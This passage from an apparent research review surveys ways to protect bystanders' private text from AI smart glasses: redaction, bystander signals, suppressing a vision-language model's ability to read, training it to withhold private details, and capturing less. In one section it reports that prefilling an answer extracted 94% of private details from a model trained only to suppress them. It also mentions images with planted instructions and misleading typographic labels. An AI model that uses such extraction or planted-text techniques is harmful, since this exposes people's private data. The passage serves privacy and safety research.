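The recall figure also gives every region equal weight, although the regions differ in importance. Participants marked some things that had nothing to do with text, such as their own hands while cracking their knuckles, so recall for text alone could be higher or lower.

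### VisShield and locating private text

*Vision Language Model Helps Private Information De-Identification in Vision Data* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents VisShield, a system built specifically for text. The user writes a definition of private information, such as "names and email addresses", ideally with an example of each. A vision-language model then finds matching text and outputs the coordinates of a box around each item, and software fills the boxes with a plain colour. A hospital could define its own format of patient number as private.

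Few existing pictures come with private text labelled, so Chen and colleagues made 20,000 by printing invented names, birth dates, phone numbers, diagnoses and other details on ordinary photos and medical images. In tests on pictures made the same way, VisShield's recall ranged from 94.27% for disease names to 99.69% for dates of birth. A simpler system used an OCR program to extract the text and a language model to judge it. On names, it scored 0.70 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, compared with 0.97 for VisShield. That language model dates from 2023, and a current one might narrow the gap.

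On real photographs, VisShield's F1 fell to 0.72 for names and 0.70 for phone numbers. That is a big drop for a safeguard, although Chen and colleagues regard the performance as good. The artificial text was probably too easy. It lay flat on the picture in clear fonts sized to at least 3% of the image, or roughly 90 pixels in a photo 3,000 pixels high. Small print half a metre from smart glasses is about 9 pixels high.

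The same arithmetic shows how much the choice of test pictures matters:

| System and test | Recall | Average misses in ten regions | Chance of at least one miss, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoVeil, all clips | 84% | 1.6 | 82% |
| EgoVeil, last fifth of clips, full memory | 92% | 0.8 | 56% |
| VisShield, names printed on pictures | 98% | 0.2 | 15% |
| VisShield, names in real photographs | About 72%, if recall equals F1 | 2.8 | 96% |

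VisShield can find an item without covering all of it. On the artificial pictures, its boxes typically overlapped the correct ones by about 90%. If the missing tenth falls at one end of a 16-digit card number, one or two digits remain visible. That would seldom matter for a card, but the same error could leave part of a short surname legible.

### Reading text in order to hide it

Software that judges text by its meaning has to read it first, so redaction seems to require the reading it is supposed to prevent. EgoVeil adds to this problem because its memory keeps descriptions of regions the wearer chose to hide, sometimes with the wearer's reasons. If those descriptions contained actual names and diagnoses, the memory would become a list of sensitive information the wearer had seen. The memory could instead store only categories, such as "home address", as Wang and Zhang do in their example.

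The most important factor is where the text is read. If the glasses or the phone read a page, mask it and discard the result, neither the company nor the wearer gets a copy. EgoVeil is currently too demanding to run on either device. It uses a segmentation model and two models with about 8 billion parameters each, and the researchers tested it offline. They suggest compressing the models or moving some of the work to the cloud, but a cloud server would need the unmasked picture to decide what to mask.

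Some detectors hide sensitive text without reading it. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *VisGuardian*, trained a small model to recognise types of household objects, including documents and screens, and to mask them by default. It took 14 milliseconds per frame on a HoloLens 2 headset and used little extra battery. Its recall on standard test pictures was only 53.6%, and at that rate it would leave between four and five of every ten sensitive objects exposed. A larger version reached 60.9%, but the researchers chose the smaller one for speed. Masking by object type also does little to distinguish harmless text, such as a restaurant menu, from sensitive text, such as a payslip.

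An object detector can work from a picture too coarse to read. Korayem and colleagues shrank each picture until its shorter side was 256 pixels before looking for a screen. If glasses did this to a 12-megapixel photo, small print 9 pixels tall would shrink to less than one pixel. Glasses could therefore mask every screen and sheet of paper without reading any of them, then read only the one the wearer points at. This would suit someone reading their own letters better than someone looking for a name on a crowded noticeboard. Another option is to remove the model's ability to read.

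### Whose preferences count

EgoVeil learns what the wearer wants hidden, which may differ from what people nearby want hidden. A wearer who has never minded showing work documents could teach the software to keep them visible, including a patient's file on someone else's laptop. The Ask option makes this worse because, when the software is uncertain about the file, it shows that part of the picture to the wearer, who might otherwise not have noticed it.

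Korayem and colleagues cite interviews in which lifeloggers were unwilling to share pictures that might violate a bystander's privacy. But not sharing a picture is easier than giving up an answer from an assistant. In the VisGuardian study, 24 people did household and work tasks with an AI assistant, and 23 of them unmasked sensitive objects when a task required it. Some revealed screens so that the assistant could read them, and one explained that "you have to let it see some things."

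The study took place in a simulated home with objects the researchers had put there, so no real stranger's privacy was at stake. Participants might have been more careful with a neighbour's laptop. Still, the study suggests that wearers will soon switch off a default that protects text if they have a reason to and can do it with a tap.

### Signals from bystanders

Bystanders could send their own preferences if the wearer's are not enough. In *BLINDSPOT*, Al Aaraj and Markopoulou (2025) built a system that gives people three ways to tell a nearby camera to blur their face. They can swipe a hand across the face, wear a small light that blinks a coded message, or carry an ultra-wideband tag, a radio device whose distance and direction the camera device can measure. The software checks that each signal comes from about the same distance as the face, so one person can't easily signal for another.

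The researchers tested the system on a phone, with 20 attempts per person in each condition:

| Signal | Range | Accuracy, one person standing in normal light | Accuracy, six people moving | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand gesture | 3 m | 90–100% | 82.5% | 0.2 seconds |
| Blinking light | 10 m | 85–100% | 81.7% | 0.6 seconds |
| Ultra-wideband tag | 10 m | 85–100% | 90.0% | 2 seconds |

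With a single person, each five-point difference represents one attempt, so the small gaps mean little. Bright light had a clearer effect, reducing the blinking light's accuracy to 65% at 10 metres. Four of the five people in a small user study preferred the tag because it was discreet. The tag was also the slowest, and recording continues during the delay, according to Help Net Security's *What if your face could say "don't record me"?*

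BLINDSPOT protects only faces, although Al Aaraj and Markopoulou suggest extending it to other content, such as licence plates. To protect text, the software would have to work out which objects belong to the person signalling. It could mask any screen or paper close to them, but this would miss a letter left on a shared table. *PoliteCamera* (2020), an earlier phone system, notifies people nearby when someone takes a photo and lets them ask for blurring. It matches each request to a face by facial attributes, so it could not match a request to a letter.

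These systems also require the bystander to act. The patient can't signal, and the hospital employee on the train would have to notice the glasses, know the right signal and have a compatible device, though no common standard exists yet.

Other researchers hide everyone by default. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't* (2026) describes a prototype that blurs faces at the moment of capture and allows decryption only with consent. *MIRAGE* (Umair, Dev and colleagues, 2026) extends this to the whole body, covering each person with a grey rectangle and encrypting the original pixels before any picture leaves the glasses. A trusted third party controls the keys, so the wearer can't uncover people at will. In tests, the detector's recall for people was 97.6%, well above EgoVeil's recall for sensitive regions. The researchers relied on the earlier design for the consent step and did not test it again.

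*See Me If You Can (2026)* reports interviews with 18 wearers and bystanders about such an approach. Bystanders considered it essential and wanted even stronger anonymisation. Wearers appreciated the protection but found the result visually limiting, and wanted to turn it on only where it was relevant. Hiding all text by default would restrict wearers more, because text such as a notice on a train has no owner to give consent. The software would therefore need an exception for public signs. It would also need to determine whose consent to seek for a patient's file open on a laptop, since the employee using the laptop may have no authority to give it.

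Marking the text itself avoids some of these problems. Korayem and colleagues built ScreenTag, a program that displays a square code in the corner of a computer screen to show whether sensitive applications are open. The code changed with what was on the screen and took up 1.11% of the display in their example. They also describe proposals for putting barcodes on private objects and drawing a marked box around confidential notes on a whiteboard. A code printed on a medical form would stay with the form and protect the patient even if nobody noticed the glasses.

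However, the camera has to be able to read the code. On a 13-inch laptop, the code in the ScreenTag example would be about 2.4 cm wide. In a 12-megapixel photo taken from 80 cm away, it would be about 69 pixels wide, and each small square would be at most about three pixels wide. Software might barely be able to decode that, but in a Lumos-style thumbnail the whole code would be only about 10 pixels wide. The glasses would therefore have to check the full-size photo for the code before using any text from it.

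Korayem and colleagues acknowledge that when the screen belongs to a bystander, the code works only if the camera's owner cooperates. The same is true of every signal that relies on the glasses to hide something. A few countermeasures work without cooperation. For example, FacePET, cited by Wang and colleagues, uses infrared lights to blind cameras. A privacy filter is the nearest everyday equivalent for a laptop.

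## Experiments in switching off a model's ability to read

Reading suppression changes the model instead of redacting the image. Ideally, the assistant could still count the passengers in a train carriage but could not read a patient's file on another passenger's laptop.

Most of the experiments so far had purposes other than protecting privacy. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) reports the most detailed test on the kind of model an assistant uses. Steinberg and Gal aimed to find where text from a picture enters a model's language processing, and to help defend against instructions planted in pictures.

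### How the edit works

A vision-language model processes its input in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every visual token and word as a list of numbers called an activation. Qwen3-VL-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, has 36 layers, and each of its activations contains 2,560 numbers.

Steinberg and Gal took pictures from EgoTextVQA, the benchmark of first-person videos, and made a copy of each one in which software had painted over the text with plausible background. They ran both versions through the model. Because the pictures differ only where the text was, subtracting one activation from the other shows what the text contributed:

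Δh = h(original) − h(text painted out)

They did this for 315 pictures and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of measurements varies most. At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation, which indicates that text changed the activations in a similar way across pictures.

To suppress reading, the software removes the main directions from the activations while the model is working:

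h(new) = h − α × [(h · p₁)p₁ + (h · p₂)p₂ + … + (h · p_N)p_N]

Here h is the activation at one layer, p₁ to p_N are the main directions, each scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the edit, which Steinberg and Gal set to 1. The dot product h · p₁ measures how far the activation extends along the first direction. Subtracting that number times p₁ from h removes that part of the activation, which is called projecting it out. The software can do this at one layer or several in a row without retraining the model.

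This works, for example, when an activation has two numbers, the first carrying only information about text and the second only information about objects. If the activation is (3, 4) and the reading direction is (1, 0), the dot product is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from the activation leaves (0, 4), which removes the information about text without changing the information about objects.

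Now suppose the reading direction is (0.6, 0.8), which mixes text and objects. The dot product is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5, and subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0, 0), so the edit removes the information about objects along with the text. The same edit would also distort the activation of a picture without text. An activation of (0, 4) would become (−1.92, 1.44), which cuts the object signal by almost two thirds and adds a false text signal.

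### How much reading the models lost

Steinberg and Gal tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, along with Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. They learned the directions from EgoTextVQA, then tested them on other EgoTextVQA pictures and two more benchmarks: OCRBench, which includes regular, irregular and artistic text, and InfoVQA, which contains questions about infographics. The table shows the largest fall in reading accuracy, in percentage points, for four of the models.

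| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 | 30.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 | 20.0 | 72.0 |
| Phi-4 | 44.3 | 4.0 | 18.0 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 | 69.0 | 29.0 |

The directions partly worked on new kinds of text, which suggests that the models handle different kinds of text partly in the same way. But the protection was very uneven. Phi-4 lost only 4 points on OCRBench, so it could still read the images in that benchmark almost as well as before.

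Even after large losses in accuracy, the models could still read some text. Qwen3-VL-4B still answered about 20% of the EgoTextVQA questions correctly, and the 8-billion-parameter version got 42.3% at its most sensitive layer. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the larger model may store the text redundantly, so removing a few directions does less damage. If so, the method might work less well on the much larger models that companies run on servers, but nobody seems to have tested this.

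The table's figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each comes from whichever layer produced the biggest fall. For Qwen3-VL-4B, that was layer 18 on EgoTextVQA, layer 30 on OCRBench and layer 4 on InfoVQA. A company would have to choose the layers before knowing what text the glasses would encounter.

The painting-over itself probably did not cause the effect. In a control experiment, the software painted over random areas without text, and the resulting edit reduced reading by only 0.1 points.

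The method is less reliable for dense documents, because it is hard to paint out the text of a full page without also disturbing the layout. This is a serious limitation for privacy, since a patient's file, a payslip or a bank letter is usually a dense page. The method works best on signs and product labels, which are mostly harmless.

### What else the models lost

Steinberg and Gal also tested the models on counting, spatial reasoning and general questions about everyday scenes. For each model, the table shows the change in each score, in percentage points, after the edit they highlight.

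| Model | Layers edited | Counting | Spatial reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17–19 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17–19 | +2.9 | −3.0 | −14.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12 | +5.6 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| Phi-4 | 8 | +4.3 | −13.2 | −12.5 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 2 | −9.7 | −44.2 | −22.0 |

Qwen3-VL-4B came through best, but its largest reading loss and its best-preserved abilities come from different edits:

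| Edit to Qwen3-VL-4B | Reading | Counting | Spatial reasoning | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers 16–20, one direction | −86.1 | −2.2 | −0.5 | −10.0 |
| Layers 16–20, three directions | −76.3 | +6.9 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| Layers 17–19, five directions | −56.2 | +4.3 | −2.0 | +1.0 |

Steinberg and Gal call the last of these edits the best, which makes sense for studying how separate the abilities are, but it would leave the model able to read roughly a third of the text. Removing three directions from layers 16 to 20 looks like a better compromise for privacy.

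Steinberg and Gal suggest that counting improved because reading competes with other visual processing for room in the activations. This is possible, but the counting results aren't very stable. For an edit to layers 17 to 20 with three directions, the paper gives a gain of 2.1 points in one list of results and a loss of 3.5 points in another. A change of a few points in counting may therefore mean little.

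In InternVL, removing one direction at layer 2 reduced the spatial score from 69.2% to 25.0%, and removing five reduced it to 4.0%. Steinberg and Gal think this is because the model receives all its visual information at the first layer and has to process text and everything else together. Qwen3-VL, by contrast, receives visual information in stages and reads text mainly around the middle of the network.

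One of their results fits poorly with this explanation. An edit to InternVL's layers 19 to 22, included as a control, reportedly lowered its reading score by 73.2 points. Counting fell by only 0.5 points and spatial reasoning by 3.7, while the score on general questions rose by a point. If that result holds up, it may be possible after all to suppress InternVL's reading with little loss of its other abilities, by editing a later stage of the network.

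### Attention heads that read

Another approach is to switch off the parts of the model that read text. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that determine which parts of the input affect the next word. In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) identified "OCR heads" by asking models to copy passkeys and sentences from pictures of pages. They gave a head a high score if it attended most strongly to the right part of the picture as the model wrote the answer.

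Switching off the 20 highest-scoring heads in Qwen2-VL-7B reduced its score on questions about document pages from 76.3 to 59.7, while switching off 20 random heads left it at about 75. In InternVL2-8B, the score fell from 39.1 to 24.2. Qwen2-VL-7B did nearly as well as before on text-only questions, scoring 56.8 instead of 58.0 on one test. The heads therefore matter much more for reading text in images than for understanding language. Even with them switched off, Qwen2-VL-7B can still read much of a medical file.

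In a similar experiment on Qwen3-VL-4B, Steinberg and Gal switched off the 93 heads, out of 720, that attended most to text. This reduced reading performance by only 8.2 points. Their projection method was far more effective, perhaps because a head can attend to text without being necessary for reading it.

Researchers disagree about how specialised OCR heads are. Baek and colleagues found little overlap between them and the heads that copy words from ordinary text. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that the two groups do overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL, and concludes that reading relies on a general ability to copy and pass on information.

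In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) identified the 10% of heads most involved in reading in four models, and showed that disabling them destroyed the models' ability to transcribe a word. But when they redirected the same heads in Qwen3-VL-8B from a written word to a bird's wing, the model produced "feathers". The heads seem to turn visual information into words even when it didn't start out as writing, so it may be hard to disable reading alone.

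This resembles the (0.6, 0.8) case in the two-number example. Disabling these heads might stop an assistant from reading a letter, but could also make the assistant worse at naming the object next to the letter. Steinberg and Gal's tests might not reveal this damage, because counting and spatial questions usually name the object for the model.

### Earlier removal of reading from CLIP

Researchers first removed reading from CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. Many vision-language models have used CLIP's picture encoder to process images. CLIP's ability to read makes it easy to fool. If someone sticks an "iPad" label on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as an iPad.

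Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, trained a "forget to spell" projection to suppress CLIP's ability to read. Ordinary CLIP matched a picture of a written word to the correct one of about 20,000 words 76.3% of the time. With the projection, it did so 1.4% of the time. Object recognition fell from 56.7% to 50.4% on ordinary pictures, but rose from 33.0% to 40.6% on pictures with unrelated words written on them. Reading was therefore fairly separable from object recognition in CLIP, though removing it noticeably reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures.

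Researchers later tried to reduce that drawback. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) breaks CLIP's activations into thousands of simpler features and adjusts selected ones to counter misleading text. In *Dyslexify* (2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues ranked CLIP's attention heads by how strongly each attended to text. They switched off heads from the top of the list, kept each change that made misleading text less effective, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point.

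This removed between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model, and raised accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 31 points. The models kept some ability to read. When the largest model had to choose the word in a picture from a short list, its accuracy fell by 20.4 points to 54.5%.

Hufe and colleagues also tried detecting the text and blurring it. In all five models, this worked better against misleading text than switching off the heads. In one model, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 79.6% with blurring, compared with 68.8% with the heads switched off. Blurring takes extra computation for every picture, while the heads need to be switched off only once. But blurring also protects privacy when the company stores the blurred picture or passes it on.

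The Dyslexify edit also protects only the single summary CLIP makes of a picture. Many vision-language models use CLIP's more detailed output for each part of the picture, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that text can still reach these models that way. Using one of their edited models in an assistant might therefore do little to stop the assistant from reading.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, made the suppression conditional. Their software first measures how strongly each reading head responds to pictures without text. It then suppresses a head only when its response to a new picture is well above that level. This reduced the average loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures across five models from 1.0 point to 0.2. Accuracy on one set of pictures with misleading text was 76.8%, compared with 82.4% when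 the suppression was always on and 45.6% with no suppression.

A switch like this could leave an assistant's vision almost unaffected when there is nothing to read. But it responds to any text, so the public notice on the train would trigger it as readily as the patient's file.

### Training a model not to read private text

*Beyond Output Suppression* (2026) comes closest to what a bystander would want. In it, Cao, Zhang and colleagues trained two models to ignore private text but keep reading the rest. Some training pictures showed a face next to invented personal details, such as a name, address, email address or phone number. Each of these had a matching picture without the details, and other pictures contained harmless text. Each model learned to describe the private pictures as though the details weren't there.

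A second training goal made the model's activations for the two matching pictures more alike. As in Steinberg and Gal's method, the difference between the activations represents the text. But Cao and colleagues leave alone the part of the difference that lies in the direction of harmless text. In the two-number example, if private details change the activation by (3, 4) and harmless text lies along (0, 1), training would push only the 3 towards zero.

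Qwen2.5-VL-7B revealed 97.7% of the private details in the test pictures without this training and none after it. On pictures that contained both private and harmless text, the trained model also revealed no private details and got only 2.4% of the harmless characters wrong. Its score on a general reading benchmark barely changed.

Cao and colleagues also showed why an assistant's refusal is weak evidence that it can't read something. They gave each trained model the first few words of the answer the original model would have given and let it continue. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained only to leave out private details had revealed none in ordinary use, but with this prompt it revealed 94.0%, while their own version still revealed none.

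Someone wearing commercial glasses probably couldn't supply the start of the assistant's answer, but the company running the model could, as could an intruder in its systems. The test is therefore most relevant to what they could extract.

The trained Qwen model did worse on less familiar material. On the pictures Chen and colleagues made for VisShield, the redaction system, it revealed 7.5% of the private details, down from 81.7%. If a patient's file contained ten such details and the errors were independent, the model would have about a 54% chance of revealing at least one. Both sets of pictures contained artificial text, and neither included small print in the background of a photo from a pair of glasses.

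The training also teaches the model to recognise types of information regardless of whom the information belongs to, so it treats a home address as private whether it is on a stranger's parcel or the wearer's own. If a blind wearer asked for help with a bank letter, the assistant could skip the name, address and phone number.

Other research on "unlearning" mostly addresses a different problem. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (2025), for example, aims to make a model forget private data it learned during training. A medical file that the assistant sees on a train was probably never in the training data, so protecting it requires a model that cannot read a page it is seeing for the first time.

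*Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) found that models made to forget people they could recognise often gave garbled or invented answers, or refused too much. Invented answers would be a particular risk with text, because a model that could no longer read a diagnosis might make one up, which could harm the patient in a different way from exposing the real one.

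### Instructions to refuse

The easiest option is to tell the model not to reveal personal information. In *Defeating Cerberus*, Zhang, Akkus and colleagues (2025) compared such written instructions with a change to the model's internal settings. They used small models built on Mistral and Vicuna, language models that are now well out of date.

A general instruction at the start of the conversation had inconsistent effects. The Mistral model refused none of the requests for personal details from tables and 29% of those from pictures that combined a face with such details. The Vicuna models refused everything, including harmless requests. Repeating the instruction with each question worked better, with refusal rates of 51% to 92%. Current models follow instructions much more reliably, so these figures are more useful as a reason to test instructions than as an estimate of how often they fail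 today.

Zhang and colleagues also found a direction in the models' activations associated with personal information, and adjusting the models along it made them more likely to refuse. The average refusal rate was 93.3%, and the models turned down very few harmless requests. The mathematics is similar to Steinberg and Gal's, but Zhang and colleagues strengthen a signal so that the model, which can still read, recognises and declines sensitive requests, whereas Steinberg and Gal remove a signal so that the model can't read.

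Refusal still gives some protection to a patient whose file is on someone else's laptop, because a curious wearer may ask once and give up. It does less to stop the company from extracting the file from the same picture later.

### Would it work on glasses?

If the assistant on the train used a model whose ability to read had been suppressed, it would be less likely to reveal the patient's file but would also struggle to translate the notice. Steinberg and Gal's method cannot distinguish text the wearer wants from text that belongs to someone else. Reading is among the main reasons people buy these glasses, and for many blind wearers it is the most important one.

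Permanent removal therefore makes more sense for a model with a narrower task. An assistant that remembers where the wearer left their keys needs to recognise objects and rooms but seldom needs to read. If continuous sensing becomes common, a model with its reading ability removed could write the everyday record, and the glasses could switch to a different model when the wearer asks about text. This would keep most documents seen in passing out of the searchable record, although some text would still be recorded if the reading ability were only partially suppressed.

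A switch is more flexible. Steinberg and Gal's edit works while the model is running, so software could turn reading off when the wearer asks how many people are waiting for a bus and back on when they ask for a translation. The software would have to determine from each question whether the answer depends on text. This takes time, and the question is sometimes ambiguous. "Which of these is mine?" could refer to coats or to labelled envelopes. A request to translate a notice would also turn reading back on for the whole picture, including any laptop screen in view.

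A switch tied to places would, like geofencing, seldom cover a train.

| Approach | What the model can still read | Main cost to the wearer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent removal | Some of all text | Poor reading of signs, menus and labels | Suppression is partial |
| Switch by task | Everything during a reading request | Wrong answers if the software misjudges the question | Nearby documents are exposed whenever the wearer wants something read |
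| Switch by place | Everything outside the listed places | Poor reading where it may be needed most | Most places with private documents aren't on the list |
| Training on private text | Harmless text and any private items it misses | May skip details in the wearer's own documents | Goes by the type of information, not its owner |
| Instruction to refuse | Everything | Some needless refusals | The text can still come out in other ways |

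None of these approaches protects a picture that is saved or sent elsewhere. If the glasses save the full-size photo, a contractor or any other model that receives it can read the file shown in it. Sending visual tokens instead of the photo is not necessarily safer. In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026), researchers recovered 21 of 24 access codes exactly from the visual tokens of Gemma 4, which has no separate picture encoder. They recovered none from two models that have one.

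Suppressing a model's ability to read is most useful when the model receives a sharp picture and reads it directly. Meta's Lumos system relies on a separate OCR program, so suppression would achieve little there. Engineers could instead skip the OCR program for questions that don't need it, which would be simpler and probably more effective than editing the model.

Switching off a model's ability to read could also reduce the danger from instructions planted in the wearer's surroundings, since a model is less likely to follow instructions it can't read. This was one of Steinberg and Gal's aims, but they did not test their edit against planted instructions. If a model still reads a fifth of the text it sees, an attacker could improve the chance of success by putting up several posters or writing one in large, simple letters.

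No product is publicly documented as using reading suppression. Meta, Google and Samsung have not announced it as a safeguard for their glasses, and none of these studies reports a commercial use. Hufe and colleagues have released their altered CLIP models for download, but they advise against using them in applications that need to recognise text, which rules out most of what people ask smart glasses to do.

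## Experiments in capturing less and protecting what is sent

Engineers can limit what the camera records instead of changing the model, or they can keep the picture on the glasses and send something less revealing.

### Pictures too coarse to read

Rearranging the formula for the number of pixels on a letter gives the resolution that hides it:

pixels across the frame = pixels per letter × (distance ÷ letter height) × field of view in radians

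The table is based on a 100-degree lens and 3 pixels per letter. Current models need about 5 pixels per letter to read even clean text.

| Text | Distance | Widest picture that hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 mm print | 0.5 m | 1,300 pixels |
| 3 mm text on a neighbour's laptop | 0.8 m | 1,400 pixels |
| 10 mm heading on the same laptop | 0.8 m | 420 pixels |
| 10 cm sign | 5 m | 260 pixels |

A picture 400 pixels wide would therefore hide both the body and the headings of a patient's file on the laptop.

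A less strict limit would be risky, because software can enlarge a coarse picture before reading it. In *VLMs Read Aloud*, Shi (2026) enlarged pictures of text whose letters were only about 6 pixels tall and had Qwen3-VL-8B transcribe them. The transcripts contained the answers to 49% of questions when the letters were enlarged to 9 pixels, and 86% when they were enlarged to 15. Enlarging the pictures added no information, so the coarse versions already held most of the text. These were clean, computer-generated pages, and a photo from a moving head would be harder to read.

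The same experiments suggest that anyone testing whether a model can read text in a coarse picture should ask for a transcript as well as an answer. At 15 pixels, on questions where the model had demonstrably recognised the evidence, it answered 55.7% correctly from the picture and 66.4% from its own transcript. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't read the text.

Many functions still work at low resolution, such as naming large objects, recognising a room or counting the people nearby. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition*, a 2026 survey, lists studies going back to 2015 in which software recognised activities in extremely coarse video. The main loss is the ability to read text, including the wearer's own letters and medicine labels.

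As a compromise, glasses could take a sharp picture only when the wearer's question requires one. *CARES* (2025) describes software that uses a small version of a picture, at most 384 pixels on a side, to predict how much detail the question requires. Across nine benchmarks, this cut visual tokens and computation by 70% to 80% with little or no loss of accuracy. CARES aims to save computation, however, and starts from a full-size picture. To protect privacy, glasses would have to take the coarse picture first. A request for a translation would still require a sharp picture, which would expose any laptop screen in view.

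Moderate reductions in video resolution and frame rate do not stop an assistant from reading text in the wearer's surroundings. When Ramachandran and colleagues streamed 3-megapixel video at two frames a second, their assistant still answered 41% of questions about text correctly, compared with 74% at 12 megapixels and 30 frames a second.

### Taking fewer pictures

Glasses can also leave the camera off until something suggests that a picture would be useful. *EgoTrigger* (2025) describes software that listens for the sounds of hands handling objects. It took 54% fewer pictures on average and performed about as well on questions about what the wearer had done or seen. *EventHOI* (2026) uses a motion sensor and a second camera, each drawing less than 10 milliwatts, to decide when to switch on the colour camera.

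Both systems aim to save power. Halving the number of pictures does not halve the exposure of a page that stays in view. If each picture had an independent one-in-five chance of yielding a line of text, taking five pictures instead of ten would only lower the overall chance from 89% to 67%. Opening an envelope also counts as handling an object, so the camera might switch on just as a letter comes into view.

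### Capturing only where the wearer looks

Yang, Alam and colleagues (*Reading Recognition in the Wild*, 2025) tried to detect when a wearer is reading, so that glasses could run OCR only then. They recorded about 100 hours from 111 people wearing Meta's Aria research glasses. Participants read books, screens, product labels and other material, and said aloud when they started and finished. They also did everyday activities without reading, sometimes with text in front of them.

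The detector uses two seconds of eye and head movements and a patch of the camera image around the point where the wearer is looking. The patch is 64 by 64 pixels, about 0.2% of the frame. With all three inputs, the detector was right 86.9% of the time. Eye movements alone, which require no outward-facing camera, gave 82.3%, and the patch alone gave 82.2%. On a separate set of recordings that included harder cases and other languages, the full detector was right 82.9% of the time.

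The patch can show that writing is present, but it is too coarse to make most small print readable. It covers 5 degrees of the view, so 2 mm letters half a metre away get about 3 pixels each. The detector is small enough to run on second-generation Aria glasses, and the researchers estimate at least four hours of continuous use.

Yang and colleagues argue that such a small patch reduces the risk of recording bystanders. This is true of the detector, but it is meant to trigger a more detailed reading, and the researchers want assistants to keep a record of what the wearer has read. The research glasses also recorded the whole scene, which software cropped afterwards. To reduce the risk, commercial glasses would have to discard everything outside the patch before storing or sending it.

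The detector also makes mistakes that matter for privacy. When text was in view but the wearer was not reading it, accuracy fell to 74.7%, so the glasses could have started OCR unnecessarily about a quarter of the time. Accuracy was only 55.5% when people read while writing or typing.

Following the wearer's gaze would help with accidental capture on the train. While the wearer looks at the notice, the patch excludes the laptop below it. Gaze tracking would not help if the wearer looked down and started to read the patient's file, because the detector should correctly report reading and OCR would then start on the file. Research on shoulder surfing suggests that curious people do read other people's screens.

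Gaze also works poorly for many blind wearers, who cannot direct their eyes at the text they want and would need another cue, such as a pointing finger. Eye movements are themselves sensitive because, as the researchers acknowledge, they can reveal a person's interests, intentions and emotional state.

### Event cameras

Each pixel in an event camera reports only when its brightness changes, whereas an ordinary camera records every pixel in each frame. Event cameras therefore cope well with movement and poor light. In *Reading in the Dark with Foveated Event Vision*, Brander, Cioffi and colleagues (2025) mounted one on Aria glasses and used the wearer's gaze to select the text to read.

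The software kept only a window of 100 by 200 pixels around the gaze point, out of 1,280 by 720, which removed about 98% of the data. A neural network converted the changes in brightness into small black-and-white pictures. Other software stitched these together as the wearer read along each line, and GPT-4o or Google's OCR service turned the result into text. If the glasses did the stitching, they would send up to 2,400 times less data than a high-resolution colour photo requires.

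Privacy improves less than the reduction in data suggests, because the software discards mostly background and keeps the text. The window covers only about 8 by 4 degrees at any moment, but once the views are stitched together, the company could receive everything the wearer has read, including a whole page of a neighbour's file.

The system does increase the risk in dimly lit rooms. At 30 lux, it got 8.3% of words wrong with GPT-4o, while OCR on the ordinary camera's pictures failed completely. Poor light currently gives some protection to papers, though not to lit laptop screens, and it would protect papers less against such a camera.

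Brander and colleagues tested black print on flat white paper and processed the recordings afterwards on other computers. In good light with little movement, the ordinary camera read the text better. The results show that gaze-limited reading is possible, but they do not yet show that a pair of glasses could do it all day.

### Reading the text on the glasses or phone

If the glasses or phone can read text themselves, they don't need to send a legible picture anywhere. Meta's Lumos showed in 2024 that this can be done within the limits of memory and battery life. Shenoy and colleagues built it with models that took up about 8 MB, and considered a 240 MB text detector from Google impractical for such a device. On a public set of photos, the on-device version of Lumos got 32.4% of words wrong, compared with 29.9% for a larger version on a server and 30.4% for Google's cloud service.

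Lumos depended on a chip designed to run AI models, which cut the time to read 100 words from 8.4 seconds to 0.94 seconds. Each reading used 0.4 milliwatt-hours. A 250 milliampere-hour battery at 3.8 volts stores about 950 milliwatt-hours, enough for more than 2,000 readings if it powered nothing else.

Text readers have since become smaller and faster. *PP-OCRv6* (2026) presents OCR models with 1.5 million to 34.5 million parameters, compared with 4 billion for even a small vision-language model. *Coati* (2026), which describes software that operates phone apps, reports that an earlier PP-OCR model reads a whole screen in less than a tenth of a second on a recent phone, but took almost six seconds to read a screen with 84 lines on one entry-level phone. The tests used sharp screenshots, which are easier to read than photos.

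| System | Where it reads | Delay | Peak memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lumos (2024) | Test device with an AI chip | 0.94 seconds for 100 words | 200 MB | 0.4 milliwatt-hours per reading |
| GLIMPSE (2026) | Glasses | 0.4 seconds for 30 words, 1.2 for 100, 5 for 1,000 | Not given | About 13% more than the same frame rate without OCR, with 100 words in view |
| Coati (2026) | Recent phone | 0.04 to 0.085 seconds per screenshot | Not given | Not given |

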